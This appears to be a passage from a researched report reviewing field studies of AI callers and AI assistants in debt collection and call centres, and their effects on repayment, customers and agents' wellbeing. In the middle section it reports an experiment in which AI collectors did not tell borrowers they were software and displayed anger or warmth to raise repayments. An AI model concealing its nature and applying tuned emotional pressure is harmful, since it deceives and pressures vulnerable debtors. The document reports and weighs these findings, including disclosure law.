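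One explanation is that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong. The data cannot show whether this is true, because borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised a machine may have differed from those who promised a person. The calls also differed in length, averaging 28 seconds with the AI and 47 seconds with a human. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, so early hang-ups do not explain the shorter calls.

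Human collectors also applied more pressure, ringing each borrower 6.1 times on day 2 compared with the AI's 4.8. Until April 2022 they could also ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues, in the first few days, and by day 4 they were doing so far more often than the AI. After the lender barred these calls until day 5, the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Part of the human collectors' advantage therefore probably came from borrowers' embarrassment in front of family and colleagues rather than from skill at persuasion.

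Borrowers whom the AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Of these borrowers, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those whom only people had called. For the twelfth payment, the figures were 50.5% and 49.2%. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI calls alienated borrowers from the company. To check whether any weak first call does similar damage, they looked at borrowers whom people first called at a weekend or whom an inexperienced caller handled. Those borrowers also repaid less at first, but the gap closed within days. However, even these weaker human calls worked much better than the AI's, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

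*Personal Communication in an Automated World* (Laudenbach and Siegel, 2025) found that late borrowers who spoke to a randomly assigned human bank agent were more likely to clear the debt than those who did not speak to one, and less likely to fall behind again.

### Harder cases for human callers

The lender upgraded its AI several times and assigned cases at random between the versions in use, so Choi and colleagues could measure how a better AI affected the people who took over from it. By day 5, the fourth version had collected 3.0 points more than the first. On day 6, the human callers who inherited the fourth version's cases collected 1.9 points less than those who inherited the first version's. (This fall is 3 points in the paper's introduction but 1.9 in its detailed results.) By day 10, the total collected was almost the same for both versions.

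The better software had already collected from more of the easily persuaded borrowers, so human callers started day 6 with harder cases. The lender collected about 10% of the overdue money on that day across all AI-first cases, so a fall of 1.9 percentage points is nearly a fifth. The task model predicts this shift in call mix. The result also supports the prediction about commission, because human callers earned performance pay on what they collected. Unless the lender adjusted the callers' targets, upgrading the software would have lowered their earnings per case.

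The evidence for this effect is thin, since it comes from one software improvement, and the paper calculates the 1.9 points by subtraction without giving a margin of error. "Harder" here also means only that a case is less likely to produce a payment that day. The lender did not record how hostile borrowers were. A borrower with no money may be polite, though a sympathetic collector may find that call more draining than an argument.

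### AI that shows anger or warmth

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Zheng Fang and colleagues, comes much closer to testing the emotionally draining task. In its two randomised field experiments, a loan-collection firm used AI callers instructed to display particular emotions and did not tell borrowers that the callers were software. The AI displayed the required emotions, both positive and negative, more accurately than human collectors did.

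Accuracy increased collections only when the instructions suited the borrower, which meant showing positive emotion to people with minor delinquencies and negative emotion to those who had repeatedly paid late. With suitable instructions, the AI collected 49% to 94% more than human collectors. With unsuitable ones it collected less, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its always following instructions. A human collector told to be stern can soften on hearing an apology, much as Sutton's collectors varied their tone with the debtor's mood.

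The AI's advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. Unlike Hochschild's collectors, software doesn't have to suppress sympathy. If the result holds elsewhere, collection firms could make the most money by giving AI the stern calls to repeat late payers, which are likely to be among the calls that wear people out. Firms would then have a financial incentive to relieve collectors of draining work, whereas the Chinese lender's incentive was to automate reminders. Debtors would be worse off, because the AI could keep sounding angry without tiring.

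### Why the results conflict

The two studies disagree widely. In the randomised experiment at the Chinese lender, AI callers had collected 24% less than people by day 5, expressed in the same terms as the other study's 49% to 94% gain. The studies differed in software, staff and borrowers, so comparing them cannot identify the cause of the disagreement, but other experiments help to narrow it down.

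Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or people. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, and judged the same chatbot to be less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

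The Chinese lender's AI was not scripted to say it was software, but borrowers could tell from its voice, so they may have reacted much as Luo's customers did. Disclosure can't explain all of the results, however. Luo's undisclosed chatbot only equalled proficient salespeople, so hiding that the caller is software can't by itself explain how an AI collects up to 94% more than human collectors. And the undisclosed AI in the emotion experiments still did worse than people when its instructions were unsuitable.

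The effect of disclosing that a caller is a chatbot also varies. In an experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found that disclosure reduced the response rate by about 11%. A driver hearing about a load of freight has more to gain from the call than someone hearing a sales pitch. Growing familiarity with AI may also have reduced the effect since 2019, but the two tasks are too different for a comparison to show whether it has.

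The law increasingly limits firms' choice over whether to disclose that a caller is an AI. American telephone law treats AI-generated voices as "artificial", and *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. A European collection firm therefore could not copy the undisclosed calls that produced the 49% to 94% gain, and disclosure might reduce or eliminate that gain.

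A caller's voice could matter even when the borrower knows who is calling. Laudenbach and Siegel found that the likeability of a human bank agent's voice affected whether borrowers paid. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) draw on five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to argue that no voice is best everywhere, and that firms have to match the voice's tone, apparent age and apparent gender to the situation. The Chinese lender used the same scripts no matter how late the borrower was.

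The strongest evidence is for the effect of the AI's instructions, because the emotion experiments changed them within debt collection and the AI went from outperforming people to doing worse than them. The borrowers in the Chinese lender's randomised experiment were all late for the second time. If they counted as repeat late payers, a stern caller might have worked better than software that said "could you please", threatened them with a bad credit record and then apologised for disturbing them. This is a guess, since nobody tested other scripts on the same borrowers.

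How well AI compares with human collectors also depends on how good those collectors are. The Chinese lender's callers earned performance pay, were free to improvise and, for part of the period, could phone a borrower's parents. Luo's chatbot looked anywhere from ordinary to outstanding, depending on the salespeople it was compared with. The same AI could therefore be a great improvement for a firm whose collectors are inexperienced and badly paid.

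### Choosing whom to call

AI can also change collectors' work by choosing whom they call. In *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (2024), Yijun Zhou describes a trial that a Dutch collection agency designed and ran between June 2020 and January 2021. Zhou analysed the trial with Qingchen Wang. The agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team of people made all the calls.

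The algorithm's choices produced higher repayment rates with fewer calls, partly because it used collectors' typed notes on earlier conversations, which gave clues to why a borrower was not paying and whether they would pay. Case selection may matter less elsewhere, since the Chinese lender's own research found that it explained little of the difference in performance between its human callers.

Collecting the same money with fewer calls could make collectors' days easier, provided the agency does not cut staff or add accounts to fill the time. An algorithm that predicts repayment will reduce abuse only if the calls least likely to bring in money also tend to be the most unpleasant, which may not be the case. An agency that wanted to spare its staff could train the algorithm to predict hostility as well, and accept somewhat lower repayments.

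### Shame and the debtor

Some of the hostility collectors face comes from debtors' shame, so debtors who feel less judged might be less angry. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) tested how people in eleven European countries react to an AI collector. The 3,514 participants read the script of a telephone call about an unpaid bill, in which the debtor spoke to either a human or an AI assistant. Both calls ended with an agreement to pay in instalments.

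After adjusting for age, gender and country, the researchers estimated that 11% of people would feel stigmatised after the AI call and 19% after the human one. The difference was larger among older participants. The human call scored slightly higher on fairness (90% against 87%) and empathy (79% against 75%), and the AI call scored slightly higher on efficiency. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the two calls.

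Participants reacted to an imagined call. They were paid about a euro and did not need any experience of debt collection. Nobody in either script refused to pay or lost their temper. The human version also described a longer wait and more pauses, which could explain its lower efficiency score. Two of the three authors work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin collection company with a commercial interest in the findings.

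Even if the finding about shame holds in real calls, reduced shame could work against the lender. A borrower who feels less judged by a machine may also feel less obliged to keep a promise to it, which would be consistent with the broken promises at the Chinese lender. Human collectors would benefit from calmer debtors only if those debtors still reached them. A debtor who ignores a polite AI for five days and then gets a call from a person may be no less ashamed, and more annoyed at the number of calls.

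### Zoey, a current AI debt collector

Nutun, a South African company that collects debts and runs call centres for other firms, publicly introduced an AI caller named Zoey in June 2026. Zoey combines existing large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with Nutun's data on how customers behave. It checks the customer's identity, estimates what they can afford and negotiates a payment plan. If the arrangement becomes complex, it passes the call and a summary to a person.

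All the figures on Zoey's performance come from Nutun. The company told ITWeb, a technology news site, that Zoey was recovering close to 10 million rand a month. In the same article, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026), the executive who led Zoey's development said it had recovered almost 7 million rand the previous month from more than 1.8 million calls, or about 4 rand per call. During a half-hour demonstration, Zoey attempted almost 6,000 calls and logged about 15 hours of conversation. That averages nine seconds per attempt, so most attempts probably reached nobody or ended almost at once.

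Nutun has also experimented with how harsh Zoey is. About five months before the launch, it changed the harshness setting. In some parts of its portfolio, the new setting brought in more money overall, even though a slightly smaller share of the customers who agreed to pay actually paid. In other parts, it worked less well. The company has not published the numbers, but this resembles Fang and colleagues' finding that the right emotion depends on the borrower.

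In September, a Nutun executive told Mzekandaba (2026), in *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*, that "the humans are handling the complex conversations", while the AI and other digital channels handle "the simplest stuff". The company says that combining the two has produced results 20% to 50% better than using either alone, but it has not explained how it made the comparison. Customers know that Zoey is a bot, and Nutun says they often find it less embarrassing to make a promise to it. It matters more whether they keep those promises, given what happened at the Chinese lender.

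Zoey is far more capable than software with seven categories of reply, but Nutun uses it similarly, giving it the simple cases and people the rest. Its executives say Zoey adds to the workforce rather than replacing it, and that much of the collection work it does would be uneconomic for people to do. If so, Zoey might not change the mix of calls that collectors handle, because nobody was making those calls before. But the company also expects its human agents' work to become increasingly complex, which would happen if AI and other digital channels took over simple calls that people used to handle.

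### Tests of language-model collectors

As of early December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have been published comparing language-model callers with human collectors on real borrowers. The closest large field trial of AI voices is in recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 job applicants whom a recruitment firm randomly assigned to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. The trial shows that software can conduct a long, consequential conversation by voice, but applicants want the job and so have a strong reason to cooperate, which most debtors lack.

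Researchers have relied on simulations to study AI debt collection. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models negotiate with debtors played by another model. They based the simulated debtors on 1,000 real conversations from a financial technology company, including some in which the debtor accused the collector of making threats or dared them to sue. Most of the models reached an agreement less than 75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached one 89% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 52%.

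The models also tended to concede too much, for instance by offering large discounts. The Chinese lender's software had the opposite fault and never offered borrowers time beyond the end of the day. Concessions can calm an angry debtor, but a creditor is unlikely to allow many. The tested models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a new AI caller could achieve. Simulated debtors also have no money to hand over, so their agreement to pay may be worth even less than a real borrower's promise.

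Legal requirements may keep even modern AI callers close to a script. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built an AI debt collector for Thailand, where collectors may not reveal a debt to unrelated people and must tell the debtor the creditor's name and the amount owed. A small language model follows the conversation, but the system can say only sentences the creditor has approved. The catalogue for one typical procedure had 57 entries. Training raised the number of test scenarios the system passed from 15 to 40 out of 43. The tests did not involve real borrowers.

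Even if such a system recognised why a debtor was angry far better than the Chinese lender's software did, it could still have no suitable reply. A creditor could add calming sentences to the catalogue, but a debtor whose situation nobody anticipated would still need a person.

### Collectors' wellbeing

None of the studies of AI debt collectors appears to have measured the wellbeing of human collectors. Choi and colleagues examined repayment, promises and wage costs. The registration of the Dutch trial lists borrowers' repayment as its only outcome, and Goetze and colleagues surveyed consumers. Nutun's published figures cover money and calls. Fang and colleagues recommend using AI to reduce burnout among frontline staff, but their abstract reports only how accurately callers displayed emotions and how much they collected. That recommendation depends on collectors being better off once software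 takes the emotional calls, which is disputed.

The Chinese lender could have tested this with little extra effort. It already assigned cases at random and kept monthly records of each in-house caller's pay, penalties and length of service. Those records could show whether callers earned less or left sooner after an AI upgrade. To learn about exhaustion, the lender could have given one group of callers only cases that the AI had already worked on and another group only fresh ones, and surveyed both groups at the start and again after a few months. Each group's target should have been the same share of what it could expect to collect. The lender would also have needed to follow up with callers who quit.

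## Field studies of AI that helps or shields human agents

AI can also change a call-centre job without taking over the calls. It can suggest what an agent should type, show the agent that a caller is upset, make an angry voice sound calmer, or open a sales call and pass on only the customers who are interested. Researchers have tried most of these uses in working call centres. In some studies they asked agents how they felt, which is a direct but crude measure of wellbeing. In others they inferred that the job had become more pleasant from how customers behaved or how many agents quit.

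### Suggested replies at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The customers owned small businesses in the United States, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem.

The AI assistant followed each chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Customers could not see the suggestions, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. The developers built the tool on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it further on past customer-service chats, marking those handled by the company's best agents. They also trained it to favour empathetic replies.

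The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and because trainers and licences were limited, people in the same team got access at different times and some never got it. The researchers compared the change in agents' results after they got the tool with the change over the same months for agents without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between agents and for events that affect everyone, such as tax season. It is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who was trained first. However, in a small randomised pilot the company ran in August 2020, the 22 agents given the tool sped up by a similar amount.

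| Outcome | Typical level without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | 0.30 more (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | 3.7 minutes shorter |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | 0.37 more |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82% | 1.3 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Customers' tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 higher |
| Agents' tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.02 higher |
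| Chats in which the customer asked for a manager | About 6% | Almost a quarter fewer |
| Quit rate among agents with under six months' service | 25% | About 10 points lower |

Weaker and newer agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool taught other agents the habits of the best ones, who had little to learn from it because they already worked that way.

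The tool also shortened chats about fairly unusual problems by 14%, compared with 10% for the most common ones. The saving on the rarest problems was 11%, perhaps because the training data contained too few examples of them. When a chatbot takes over agents' routine work, unusual problems will make up more of what is left. An AI assistant could make those problems easier to solve, though the customers who have them are not necessarily angry.

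### What happened when the tool failed

The AI assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes or hours, and agents had to write their own replies. The researchers used these outages to test whether agents had learned from the suggestions or were only copying them.

During outages, when the tool showed no suggestions, agents who had used it for three months worked faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for just a month were not much faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

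This is evidence that the tool built skill, at least over the first few months. The evidence is imprecise because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. The estimated time savings were larger during outages than when the tool was working, which is hard to believe as a measure of what agents had learned.

### Politer customers and fewer resignations

Customers in this company's chats sometimes swore at agents or typed in capitals. After agents got the AI assistant, the average tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, as scored by a language model. This may have been because agents solved problems sooner, chose more sympathetic words or wrote more natural English, but the study does not establish which. Requests for a manager also fell, which suggests that customers had more confidence in the agents.

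Politer customers should leave agents with less irritation to hide, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not directly measure stress or job satisfaction. The score for agents' own messages can't show how they felt, because agents sounded cheerful even before the tool arrived, as the job required. An agent who was surface acting all day would have scored as well as one who enjoyed the work.

An average can also improve while the worst chats stay as bad as ever. Agents with the tool dealt with more customers, so requests for a manager fell less per hour than per chat. The figures in the table imply that in 100 hours of work, an agent went from 240 chats to 277, and from about 14 requests to 12 or 13. The hourly fall is about 13%, roughly half the fall per chat.

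The drop in resignations is perhaps the most striking result, since people are likely to stay longer in a job that wears them out less, but it is also among the least certain. An agent can quit only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person before and after getting the tool. They compared agents who had the tool with agents without it who had worked there equally long. If managers tended to give the tool to people they expected to stay, agents with the tool would resign less often even if it had no effect.

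Agents may also have stayed for the money. Bonuses for speed and solved problems made up an estimated 20% to 40% of their pay, and managers believed the tool had raised these bonuses. The managers warned that the gain might not last, because companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, so agents could face job cuts as well as higher targets, even if their customers are friendlier.

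Fewer resignations also save the employer money. According to industry estimates the researchers cite, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000.

The tool used an early language model, and most of the rollout took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A current assistant should give better advice on a wider range of problems. But a company that can buy one can also buy software that answers customers directly, which this company could not do in 2020. The study is good evidence about what happens when AI helps people with chats they would have handled anyway, but it provides little evidence about agents who get only the chats that AI could not finish.

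### A larger trial with smaller effects

Agents at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, were already in that position. Customers there go first to a chatbot, which can pass them to a person if it does not solve the problem. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial from early 2024 in which Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an AI assistant. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what the agent might do about it.

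Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Average ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who gave one of the two lowest scores fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using them to always using them would raise an agent's ratings by 0.18 points.

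The higher ratings in the Alibaba trial support the idea that an assistant can make customers more content, although only about 15% of chats received a rating. Random assignment makes this result more secure than the one from the software company. Ni and colleagues note that a 2026 paper by Zhang and Narayandas also found that AI suggestions improved customers' mood in online chats. The effect on agents can again only be inferred, because the Alibaba trial measured speed, ratings and repeat contacts.

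As at the software company, weaker agents benefited more. The best fifth of Alibaba's agents received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers contacted support again. These agents typically handled two or three chats at once, and when they used the suggestions, they took longer to return to each customer. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted their already effective way of working.

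### Agents' own reports of their mood

Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a similar tool and did ask agents how they felt. An American meal-delivery company gave its chat agents an AI assistant on randomly chosen dates between January and September 2021. At the end of each workday, agents recorded whether they had worked by chat, email or phone, and rated their mood on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

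Agents who worked only in chat became happier once they had the assistant, and newer agents improved the most. The average agent without AI needed more than a year's experience to be as happy as a new recruit with it. This is direct evidence that AI assistance can improve how agents feel, and it makes the drop in resignations among new agents at the software company more believable.

The assistant was not available by phone or email, and agents who also worked in those channels felt worse without it once they had got used to it in chat. This drop was large enough to make the assistant's average effect across all agents negative. Zhang and Narayandas conclude that the assistant had raised agents' expectations of the rest of the job, and their interviews with agents supported this.

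The result for mixed-channel agents is less certain than the one for chat-only agents. The company randomised when agents got the assistant but not which channels they worked in, and the paper is inconsistent about how it classified days when agents with AI access worked by phone or email. Still, the possibility is worth checking because many call centres introduce AI in one channel at a time.

Agents with the AI assistant were less likely to report a negative mood, but also less likely to say they were very happy. In interviews, they said they got satisfaction from helping customers. The tool's suggested replies followed a pattern of offering help, apologising, acknowledging the customer's feelings and saying thank you, so an agent could send an apology with a click. That would spare a tired agent the effort of sounding sorry, but it would also take away the satisfaction of finding the right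 words from an agent who really was sorry. Hochschild's flight attendants had taken the same kind of satisfaction in deep acting when they had time for it.

A daily mood rating is a better guide to an agent's wellbeing than a customer's choice of words, but it doesn't measure exhaustion, since an agent can enjoy a day's work and still be worn out by the end of it.

### Showing agents how a caller feels

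Telephone agents have to work out a caller's mood while looking for a solution. In *Half human, half machine*, Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues (2020) tested software meant to help with this at the call centres of two Dutch pension funds. It analysed the caller's voice every three seconds and displayed one of seven emoticons, for anger, fear, happiness, surprise, disgust, sadness or no clear emotion. It gave no advice on what to do. The software detected about 67% of the emotions that expert listeners had identified.

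For four weeks, forty agents, half of them with the software, answered a few questions after each of 2,459 calls. Those with the software reported trying harder to influence the caller's emotions (4.9 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and having more success. According to the emotions agents noted at the start and end of each call, the caller's mood improved in 67% of calls with the software and 58% without it.

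The agents felt no better with the software. Their average wellbeing was 5.98 with it and 6.00 without it, and their stress was slightly higher with it, at 1.58 compared with 1.42. Henkel and colleagues' explanation is that agents felt better when they cheered up a caller, but some strain from using the new technology cancelled out this benefit. They expect the strain to fade with practice and leave only the benefit. That may happen, but four weeks was too short to find out.

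The software led agents to do more emotional work. An agent who sees a sad face on the screen may feel obliged to do something about it, even after many sad callers that day. The extra effort can be worthwhile when it succeeds, but perhaps less so when the agent has nothing to offer the caller.

There was also little distress for the software to relieve. Agents were already near the top of the scale for wellbeing and near the bottom for stress, and only 139 of the calls began with anger. A busy complaints line could produce a different result. Because agents could decline to take part, the sample may also have favoured people comfortable with technology. Participants judged callers' emotions themselves, so the emoticons could have influenced their answers. With only 20 people in each group, a few unusually tense agents could account for the small difference in stress.

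### Softening angry voices

AI can also hide some of the caller's anger from the agent. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank (2024) announced that it was developing "Emotion Canceling" software to protect workers from abusive customers. A research institute that SoftBank had set up with the University of Tokyo and others joined the project. The resulting system, SoftVoice, changes features of the caller's voice such as pitch and intensity during the call, so the agent hears the same words in a calmer tone.

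SoftBank (2026) reports that, in tests during development, voices processed by SoftVoice scored more than 30% lower on an index of perceived anger than unprocessed ones. The company found no measurable harm to call quality or to the time agents took. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the index measures how angry a voice sounds, not whether agents who use SoftVoice for a month are less exhausted or less likely to quit.

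CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publicising research results, describes a call-centre trial of related software that made speech clearer and added a "smile" to the voice. Sales per hour rose by 3% to 6%. Sales don't measure wellbeing, but the increase suggests that changing how people sound can affect what happens on a call.

Voice softening probably brings only partial relief, because it leaves the caller's words unchanged. Altman and colleagues' chat agents slowed down after negative messages, so words alone can evidently make a conversation harder. Agents also need to know how angry a caller is. A collector who tries to calm an angry debtor, as Sutton's collectors did, has to notice the anger first, and an agent who hears only mild annoyance might answer too casually and make matters worse. A call centre could avoid this problem by softening the voice and displaying the original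 emotion on the screen, which would combine SoftVoice with the Dutch software.

A fair trial would randomly assign agents to softened or ordinary calls for several months, then compare their exhaustion, sick leave and resignations. It should also check what callers experience, since they would not know that the agent was hearing a softened version of the call.

### Protection without AI

Companies can also protect agents through their own policies. In *Protecting Workers From Rude Customers to Enhance Organizational Identification*, Kim, Murthy and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre agents at a multinational insurance company in Korea. They examined how effective agents believed the company's policies for shielding them from rude customers were, and whether supervisors practised "servant leadership", a style that puts the needs of staff first. The study's abstract does not mention AI.

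The outcome was organisational identification, or how strongly agents feel they belong to the company. It tended to fall the longer an agent had worked there, which Kim and colleagues attribute to years of hiding their feelings from rude customers. Agents identified more with the company if they thought it protected them well or if their supervisors put staff first.

Identification with an employer is related to wellbeing but distinct from it, since a loyal employee can be exhausted. The association also doesn't show that better policies would increase identification, because agents who already like their employer may give its policies more credit than they deserve. The study is useful mainly as a reminder that AI tools should be compared with policy changes, such as letting agents end abusive calls. A trial that compared voice-softening software only with doing nothing would not show whether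 the software was better than such a change.

### AI that opens sales calls

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, came closest to testing whether people find the rest of a job more rewarding once software takes the repetitive part. They worked with a telemarketing company whose agents sold credit cards by phone. In the new arrangement, an AI caller opened the conversation from a script and found out whether the customer was interested. If so, a human agent took over to try to make the sale.

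The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to this arrangement or to agents who worked without AI. They also divided 40 agents into a stronger and a weaker group. They measured creativity as the share of customers' questions that agents answered successfully, counting only questions the AI had not been trained to answer. In a summary with the same title, Temple University (2025) reports that agents working with AI answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold almost twice as many cards.

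These results concern performance. The evidence on wellbeing comes from interviews with 28 of the agents, which *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes in more detail. Before the change, agents spent most of their time trying to get through, being hung up on, or having very short conversations. Afterwards, almost every call they took was a real conversation. Agents in both groups recognised that the work had become harder.

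The stronger agents still reported better moods, higher morale and more enthusiasm for the customers they spoke to, and most wanted AI to take over more of the unproductive calls. The weaker agents said they felt nervous, demoralised and rejected. They now had one demanding customer after another and often could not answer their questions. Many wanted the AI's role to stay as it was because they feared the job would become even harder. Luo and colleagues report that every group did better with AI than without it, so a rise in a team's sales would have been a poor guide to how its weaker members felt.

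Agents who struggle with serious customers may lose a source of rest when AI takes over the easy and dull parts of the job, as in the worked example of the call mix. Luo and colleagues recommend more training and more sharing of scripts between agents, which the weaker agents had asked for.

The task that AI took over was also unusually unpleasant for a repetitive one. In an article from Temple University (2025), Luo called it "the boring part of the job, the rejection". In telephone sales, the calls that are easiest to automate also wear people down, whereas the password resets that a chatbot takes from a customer-service agent are dull but usually friendly. The relief that the stronger sales agents felt may therefore not carry over to customer service. It could carry over to debt collection, where the first call to a late payer is repetitive and often unwelcome. However, the harder cases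 at the Chinese lender suggest that collectors who take over from AI would need the skills of the stronger sales agents.

Interviews are useful for learning why people like or dislike a change, and here they revealed a difference that the sales figures alone would have hidden. They are less useful for measuring the size of that difference. A questionnaire on exhaustion, given to agents in both arrangements before and after the change, would have shown whether the stronger agents gained more than the weaker ones lost.

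The two ways of using AI help different people. Suggested replies give weaker agents knowledge they lack and leave their mix of work unchanged. When AI passes on only the interested customers, it removes easy work and leaves agents with work that requires skills the weaker ones lack. A company could combine the two by having AI open the call and then advise the person who takes over. The experiment did not include such a tool, so it is unknown whether this would reassure the weaker sales agents.

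### Working in the presence of AI

All the sales agents, strong and weak, recognised that AI might eventually replace them, but most still supported the company's use of it. The thought of being replaceable can affect people before any software changes their work, as Gans's model of meaning predicts. *Thinking Skills Don't Protect Service Workers from Replacement by Artificial Intelligence* (Vorobeva, El Fassi and colleagues, 2022) examined this in five studies, distinguishing "thinking" tasks, such as analysis, from "feeling" tasks, such as communicating with people and maintaining relationships.

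The first study analysed 18,869 Twitter posts about AI and jobs, and the second surveyed 419 people from service businesses in Portugal. The other three were online experiments. In one, freelance workers concentrated on either the thinking or the feeling tasks in their own jobs and then predicted how well they would perform. In another, participants expected to compete against an AI, a person good at thinking tasks or a person good at feeling tasks.

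Among people who had AI in mind, those who focused on thinking tasks were more afraid of being replaced and expected to perform worse than those who focused on feeling tasks, apparently because they compared themselves with the software and felt less able. Competing against a person who was good at thinking tasks had a similar effect, and competing against one who was good at feeling tasks reversed it. The response therefore seems to come from comparing oneself with a strong rival, human or machine.

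Fear of replacement is unpleasant and relevant to job security, but the experiments did not follow workers through a day of calls or measure exhaustion. If the results apply to call centres, agents who fix billing errors would feel more threatened by AI than agents who comfort bereaved customers. If AI took over the technical questions and left agents the emotional calls, their days would then be harder, but they would worry less about losing their jobs.

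That comfort depends on people believing that software is bad with feelings, which was easier to assume in 2022. Fang and colleagues' AI callers displayed emotions more accurately than human collectors, and an agent who hears such a caller soothe an angry customer may start comparing themselves with AI on emotional tasks too.

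## What call-centre workers report after AI arrives

Agents can report things that repayment and sales figures don't measure, such as how many callers were already angry when they got through. In interviews and surveys since 2023, agents in Austria and South Korea have mostly described failing chatbots and callers who are angrier as a result. Industry surveys in Europe and North America have found more contented agents. Almost none of this research measured the job before AI arrived, so comparisons with the past depend on what agents remember.

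### From a failed chatbot to an angry caller

Oder and Béland (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence, emotional labor, and the quest for sociological and political imagination* that flawed generative AI tools increased agents' emotional labour at an Austrian call centre. In March 2023, Oder interviewed eleven agents in Vienna and three members of their works council, which represents employees within the company. The article builds on Oder's 2023 master's thesis of the same title, which describes the interviews in detail.

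The article calls the tools generative AI, but the thesis describes chatbots, automated instructions and a voice menu that asked callers what they wanted and routed the call. ChatGPT had been public for only four months at the time, so the agents were probably describing mostly older technology.

The trouble typically began when a customer had a problem and the company sent them first to the chatbot or voice menu, which misinterpreted the request. One agent described a private customer who said "six", but the menu registered a different number and sent the call to the wrong department. At other times the menu kept repeating that it had not understood, or the chatbot gave one wrong answer after another.

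Shouting at the software achieved nothing, so customers took their anger out on the first person who picked up. One agent remarked that it is "much more fun when you give an employee hell". Agents had to calm these customers down before starting on the problem the software had left unsolved. These are the failed routine calls in the call-mix example, which come back as difficult ones.

Besides the faulty software, sales targets also made these calls harder. Agents said that management's ideal call ended with the customer's problem fixed and two or more extra products sold, even if the customer had rung in a rage. Agents who thought the customer didn't need the products had to display emotions they didn't feel while selling them, and some customers later rang back to cancel.

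Many of the agents were proud of their ability to settle a conflict, and they did not dislike every emotional call. One described a customer who was crying over a bill and could not continue the call. The agent suggested that they both calm down, rang back ten minutes later and sorted it out. An agent can only do this if the employer allows a break in the middle of a case.

Oder and Béland also hypothesise that the extra emotional labour keeps agents from seeing their troubles as part of a wider change, or from making political demands about it. Most of the agents expected little change to their jobs within five years, and none looked to the government for help. But they may have based their expectations on experience, since someone who corrects a voice menu's mistakes every day has good reason to doubt that it will soon replace them. Interviews at a single point in time can't show whether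 emotional labour influenced these expectations.

The works council found the first volunteers by advertising a study of "automation in the workplace", and some of them then suggested colleagues. People with complaints about automation may have been keener to take part. Agents also hear mainly from customers whose problems the chatbot failed to solve, because the others have no reason to ring. Agents can therefore describe their own calls well but can't easily judge how often the chatbot works. Eleven interviews are enough to show how a failed chatbot can make an agent's day worse, but not how often this happens or how many angry calls it prevents when it works.

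### A survey of South Korean agents

Between September and November 2025, the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed a larger group about the same problem. The 168 respondents worked at call centres across South Korea, only some of which had introduced AI. Lee (2026) reported the main results in *S. Korea*.

| What the institute asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Complaints per day before AI | 8.55 |
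| Complaints per day after AI | 10.08 |
| Had received complaints caused by AI | 63.1% |
| Had expected AI to improve working conditions | 23.7% |
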